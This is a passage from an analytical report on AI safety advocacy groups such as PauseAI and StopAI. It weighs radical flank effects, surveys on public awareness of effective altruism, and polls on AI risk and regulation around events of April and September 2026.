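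Elmore describes the refusal first-hand, but she infers the funder's motives. The financial link between Anthropic and Open Philanthropy's main donors makes her explanation possible. But the funder may have had more ordinary reasons. For example, it may have thought a pause unworkable, doubted that a new protest group could achieve one, or feared for its reputation. An outsider can't tell from the refusal alone which explanation is right. Evidence that the funder supported similar groups except when their demands threatened Anthropic would support Elmore's explanation.

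The refusal also left PauseAI freer than many mainstream groups. Critics can often trace a policy organisation's funding to Coefficient Giving, but they will have more trouble doing so with PauseAI. Elmore says that PauseAI "is not an EA organization". Some personal ties remain, since the German branch looks for local leaders partly in EA and AI safety groups.

### Looking for a flank effect

Direct evidence of a radical flank effect would be a lawmaker or company citing StopAI as a reason to deal with a mainstream group or to turn one away. There is no clear public example of either. Bricmont's request comes closest to the first, but she asked for broad public support because she wanted reassurance from voters, not an escape from radicals. A company has little reason to announce that a blockade made it more cooperative, because that would invite another one.

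Signs of assimilation are easier to find, though they come from commentators and reporters. Weiss-Blatt treats PauseAI, StopAI and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as parts of one problem. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when Altman's home was attacked, and reporters were asking about the suspect when she landed. She complained of being "smeared" with a connection to the attack, but did not say that any member had cancelled a meeting. A cancellation would have been much stronger evidence of a negative flank effect than a reporter's question.

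Elmore expects the confusion to fade as people learn more about AI and critics find it harder to paint all the groups "with one brush". That may take a while, because most AI safety groups are much less familiar to the public than Friends of the Earth was during the M25 protests. Mainstream groups could test directly for a flank effect by checking their calendars to compare how many meetings legislators granted them in the weeks before and after 10 April 2026.

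## Surveys on effective altruism, AI protest and support for AI regulation

A tie to effective altruism can hurt an AI safety group's public image only among people who know what effective altruism is, and very few Americans do. Rethink Priorities, a think tank with close ties to EA, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. It estimated that 12 per cent would pick "effective altruism" from a list as a term they had heard of, but 8 per cent claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. Rethink Priorities then asked people who said they understood EA to explain it. It found that 1 to 2 per cent of adults knew what EA was by a lenient standard, and fewer than 1 per cent by a strict one.

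### What Americans know and think of EA

Most Americans had still not heard of effective altruism (EA) after FTX's collapse. *How many people have heard of effective altruism* describes a survey of 6,130 Americans in April 2022, seven months before the collapse. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* reports that about 19 per cent claimed to have heard of EA and 2.6 per cent passed the strictest checks. In a survey after the scandal, it puts the share claiming awareness at 16 per cent.

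The FTX scandal is better known than the effective altruism movement. In the 2025 survey, 20 per cent of respondents said they had heard of Sam Bankman-Fried and 16 per cent of FTX, both slightly fewer than the year before. Only 4 per cent had heard of Open Philanthropy, and no more respondents said they had heard of William MacAskill than of an invented name. Most people who remember the fraud probably don't, therefore, connect it with effective altruism.

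Among people familiar with EA, 65 to 70 per cent had a positive view of it and 20 to 28 per cent a negative one, depending on how strictly Rethink Priorities judged their knowledge. These figures are rough, because 1 per cent of the sample is only about 56 people, which gives a margin of error of at least 12 points. In the previous year's survey, *Pulse 2024*, 51 per cent of those who passed the strict test had a positive view and 38 per cent a negative one, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two years.

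People who knew of both EA and FTX rated EA lower than those who had not heard of FTX (4.4 versus 5.6 on average). The gap is consistent with stigma by association, but people who follow financial news may differ from others in many ways that affect their view of EA.

At the highest estimates, 2 per cent of American adults knew of EA in early 2025 and 28 per cent of those viewed it negatively, so about one adult in 180 both knew of EA and disliked it. Even if all of them had turned against AI safety because of its tie to EA, national polls would not have detected the change. A group that renounced EA would be telling most of the public about a connection they had never heard of.

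The administration's campaign against EA in September 2026 may have changed this. Singer cites *The Economist* of 1 October 2026 as finding majority support for EA among people familiar with its ideas, and contrasts this with President Trump's net approval of −26. The comparison is unfair to Trump because his rating comes from the whole public, not just people familiar with his ideas. Pollsters also need to check whether people who say they are familiar with EA really are. YouGov once found that 22 per cent of Americans were familiar with it, a figure that *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* argues cannot be right.

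Most people who had never heard of EA also responded positively to a short description of it (about 57 per cent, with 36 per cent neutral and 7 per cent negative). The description said that effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of doing good, and gave the cost-effectiveness of charities as an example. It named global poverty, factory farming and risks to the long-term future, "such as artificial intelligence", as the main causes. A hostile description would presumably have drawn a less favourable response.

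The reaction also varied by party, with 67 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans positive. Approval of the description had fallen slightly since 2024, with the largest drop among Republicans. Republicans were therefore becoming less favourable to EA well over a year before the White House memo, so if a poll now finds them hostile to EA, the campaign cannot explain all of that hostility.

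### Labels, themes and messengers

Rethink Priorities has also run experiments on what effective altruists should call their work, a question they had debated with almost no data. Participants reacted to terms, descriptions, or both. According to a summary on EA's online forum, people consistently liked "longtermism", the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority, less than the other terms. They generally preferred specific causes, such as AI safety and pandemic preparedness, to EA or longtermism. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" also did fairly well.

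These results support calling the work AI safety instead of EA, as many people in the field already do. But they are only about how much people like a name. A voter might dislike the phrase "effective altruism" and still not care that a group proposing safety tests once took money from effective altruists.

A group's message may hurt it more than its association with EA. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested several themes on 1,063 people, and jobs and children did best while the risk of human extinction did worst. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, also found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. If the message does matter more, a group that leaves EA but still talks mainly about extinction will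 have solved only the smaller problem.

Arguments about extinction can nevertheless persuade people who hear them at length. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to come and was already worried, so the result is weak evidence about people who would not have attended. It does suggest that newcomers aren't necessarily put off by the more alarmed wing of AI safety when they hear its case in full.

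AI safety groups have begun to use other people's reputations to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the popular science programme SciShow got 1.8 million. These figures indicate how many people a familiar presenter can reach, but they do not measure how many viewers agreed, or whether viewers would have agreed less if ControlAI had presented the argument itself.

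The public's view of AI companies is much clearer than its view of EA. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, 74 per cent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A mainstream group's ties to Anthropic could do it more harm with voters than its ties to EA. This is closer to the complaint of critics within AI safety than to the White House's complaint. However, the question was about trust in general, and people who distrust company leaders might still find a warning about AI more convincing from someone who profits from AI.

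None of these studies varied whether the same AI safety message came from an effective altruist, a pause activist, an independent scientist or a company. No experiment appears to have tested directly for a radical flank effect in AI protest either. Researchers could easily adapt the climate experiment by Simpson and colleagues. Participants would read about either a peaceful march or a blockade of OpenAI's offices, then about a policy group that wants safety tests. A second version could mention EA funding to a random half of the participants. Until someone runs such a study, predictions about StopAI's effect on other AI groups rest on research about animals, catering and fossil fuels.

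### Polls before and after April and September 2026

In April 2026 a man who had posted in the protest groups' forums allegedly attacked Sam Altman's home, and in September the administration began its campaign against EA. Both events tied AI safety to something disreputable in front of a national audience. If association with violence or EA damages the cause, worry about AI and support for regulating it might have fallen afterwards.

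Pollsters can measure a change in opinion only by asking a question in the same words before and after an event, and Our World in Data points out that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete* (2026) gives Quinnipiac's earlier trend on employment, which is useful because it ended before either event.

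| Repeated question | Earlier poll | Later poll | Event between the polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs (Government Technology, from Quinnipiac) | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | Neither |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) | Attack on Altman's home |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | The attack and the campaign against EA |

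Answers to the two questions asked both before and after an event barely changed. If each Quinnipiac poll interviewed about 1,000 people, chance could produce a difference of 4 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 2. The share expecting more good than harm was 34 per cent both times. Pew's figure jumped from 38 per cent in 2022, when ChatGPT was new, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since 2023.

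These results are hard to reconcile with the impression, which Nolan and Forlini reported in their late-September *Fortune* article on EA, that hostility to AI had grown since the administration's campaign began. Their evidence was the *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but a single measurement cannot show an increase. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, gives them more support.

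Some of that rise began before either event, though. YouGov (2025) had already found that more people were worried about AI ending the human race than in March 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also reports that more Americans than in past years think AI does more harm than good.

Other polls from September measured how concerned people were, but not whether their concern had changed. Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That wording tends to produce a high number, because people may say they are concerned about an outcome they think is terrible but unlikely. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, asks people to list three possible causes of human extinction, in a question that doesn't mention AI. In a recent update, 34 per cent of American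 respondents named AI.

Support for regulation was also high. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed. Given four options for the pace of development in the same poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. The option to stop is close to what PauseAI asks for. In March, 74 per cent had said that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, but that was a different question, so the two polls do not show that support rose.

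### Why the polls do not show that the attacks failed

The campaign against EA came in the same weeks as Jacob Coxon's resignation, the AI companies' calls for slower development and news of hacks by AI agents, including the hack of an Australian government health database that Singer mentions. Any of these other events could have made people more worried about AI, whatever they thought of effective altruists.

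Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hacks and warnings alone would have raised the share expecting harm from 55 to 60 per cent, and that the campaign persuaded 7 per cent of the public to stop worrying. The poll result would then have been 53 per cent, as it was. It would also have been 53 per cent if neither the hacks and warnings nor the campaign had any real effect and the small drop were chance. The polls cannot show which of these happened because there was no September with the hacks but without the campaign for comparison.

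The April attack has fewer complications, but Pew's earlier poll was taken about ten months before it, and other news in that time could also have changed opinion. Quinnipiac's March poll, taken less than two weeks before the attack, would have made a good baseline for a poll in late April. By September, any brief reaction could have disappeared.

Another limitation is that the poll questions cover AI and not the people who warn against it. In several of the climate experiments, protesters lost support while their cause did not, and the same could happen here. A voter might come to see the Center for AI Safety as part of a doomsday cult and still want safety standards, and the polls would show no harm. Regulation could remain popular while the organisations best prepared to draft it lost members, donors or invitations to testify.

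If the campaign worked, it should have widened the gap between Republicans and Democrats, because Republicans should have been more receptive to it. In September, 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 53 per cent of Democrats, according to YouGov. But the gap may have been just as wide in the spring, and Republicans did not adopt the administration's priorities. *Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September and found that 76 per cent put safety before innovation, while 12 per cent put innovation first. Among Republicans the split was 73 to 18. Only 40 per cent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 42 per cent were unsure.

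A more direct check would be to repeat the 2025 survey on EA with the same knowledge test and description. If more people now recognise EA and fewer of them like it, the campaign probably damaged EA's reputation. Asking those people about AI safety groups as well would begin to show whether the damage had spread to them.

### Officials and their staff

National averages are a poor guide to how many legislative staff know of EA. In the 2025 survey, awareness was higher among people with more education and higher incomes and among those aged 25 to 45, and higher still among people who had attended certain elite universities. Men were two to three times as likely as women to know of EA. Policy staff in Washington are often young graduates, and those who work on AI have professional reasons to learn who funds whom. Far more than 1 per cent of them probably know what EA is, and they would notice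 a tie to it that most voters would miss.

There is very little direct evidence of what policymakers make of it. Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers see AI safety "as either something to lean into" or something to push back against, as the administration does. She blames the money going to the opposing camps. This is one observer's impression, and her organisation competes with AI safety groups for officials' attention. If she is right, some officials react to the whole field as one camp, and may still see an organisation as part of it after the organisation drops its EA label or EA money.

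The field deliberately made itself familiar to these people. According to the same article, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, which gave AI safety a supply of people in think tanks and the federal government.

Officials can still ignore public opinion on AI fairly safely. The Argument, an American magazine, found that only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25 per cent thought humanity could go extinct but did not rank AI as an important issue. With so few votes at stake, a staff member's opinion of the group asking for a meeting may matter more than the support of 86 per cent for safety standards. If AI becomes an issue that decides elections, officials will have a stronger reason to listen to proposals from groups whose origins they dislike.

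A survey experiment could measure how much a tie to EA matters to congressional staff. Researchers could send them all the same two-page proposal for safety tests and ask whether they would recommend a meeting. A random half would see Coefficient Giving named as the funder, and the other half would see a foundation with no link to EA. A few hundred replies would be enough to detect a large penalty, and a policy group would learn more from them than from another national poll about how much its EA-linked grants hurt it with staff.
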